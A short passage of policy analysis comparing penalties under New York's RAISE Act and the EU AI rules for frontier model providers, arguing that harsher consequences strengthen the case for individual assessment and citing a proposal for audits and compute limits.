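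A crude criterion does less damage when the consequences of meeting it are mild. According to Chip Dispatch, New York's maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In the EU, a fine of 3 percent of turnover would be €300 million for a company with turnover of €10 billion, and the Commission can also restrict or withdraw a model. Because the consequences are more severe in the EU, providers there have a stronger claim to an individual assessment. The same could become true in New York. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a proposal for independent audits and possible limits on the computing power that companies may use.
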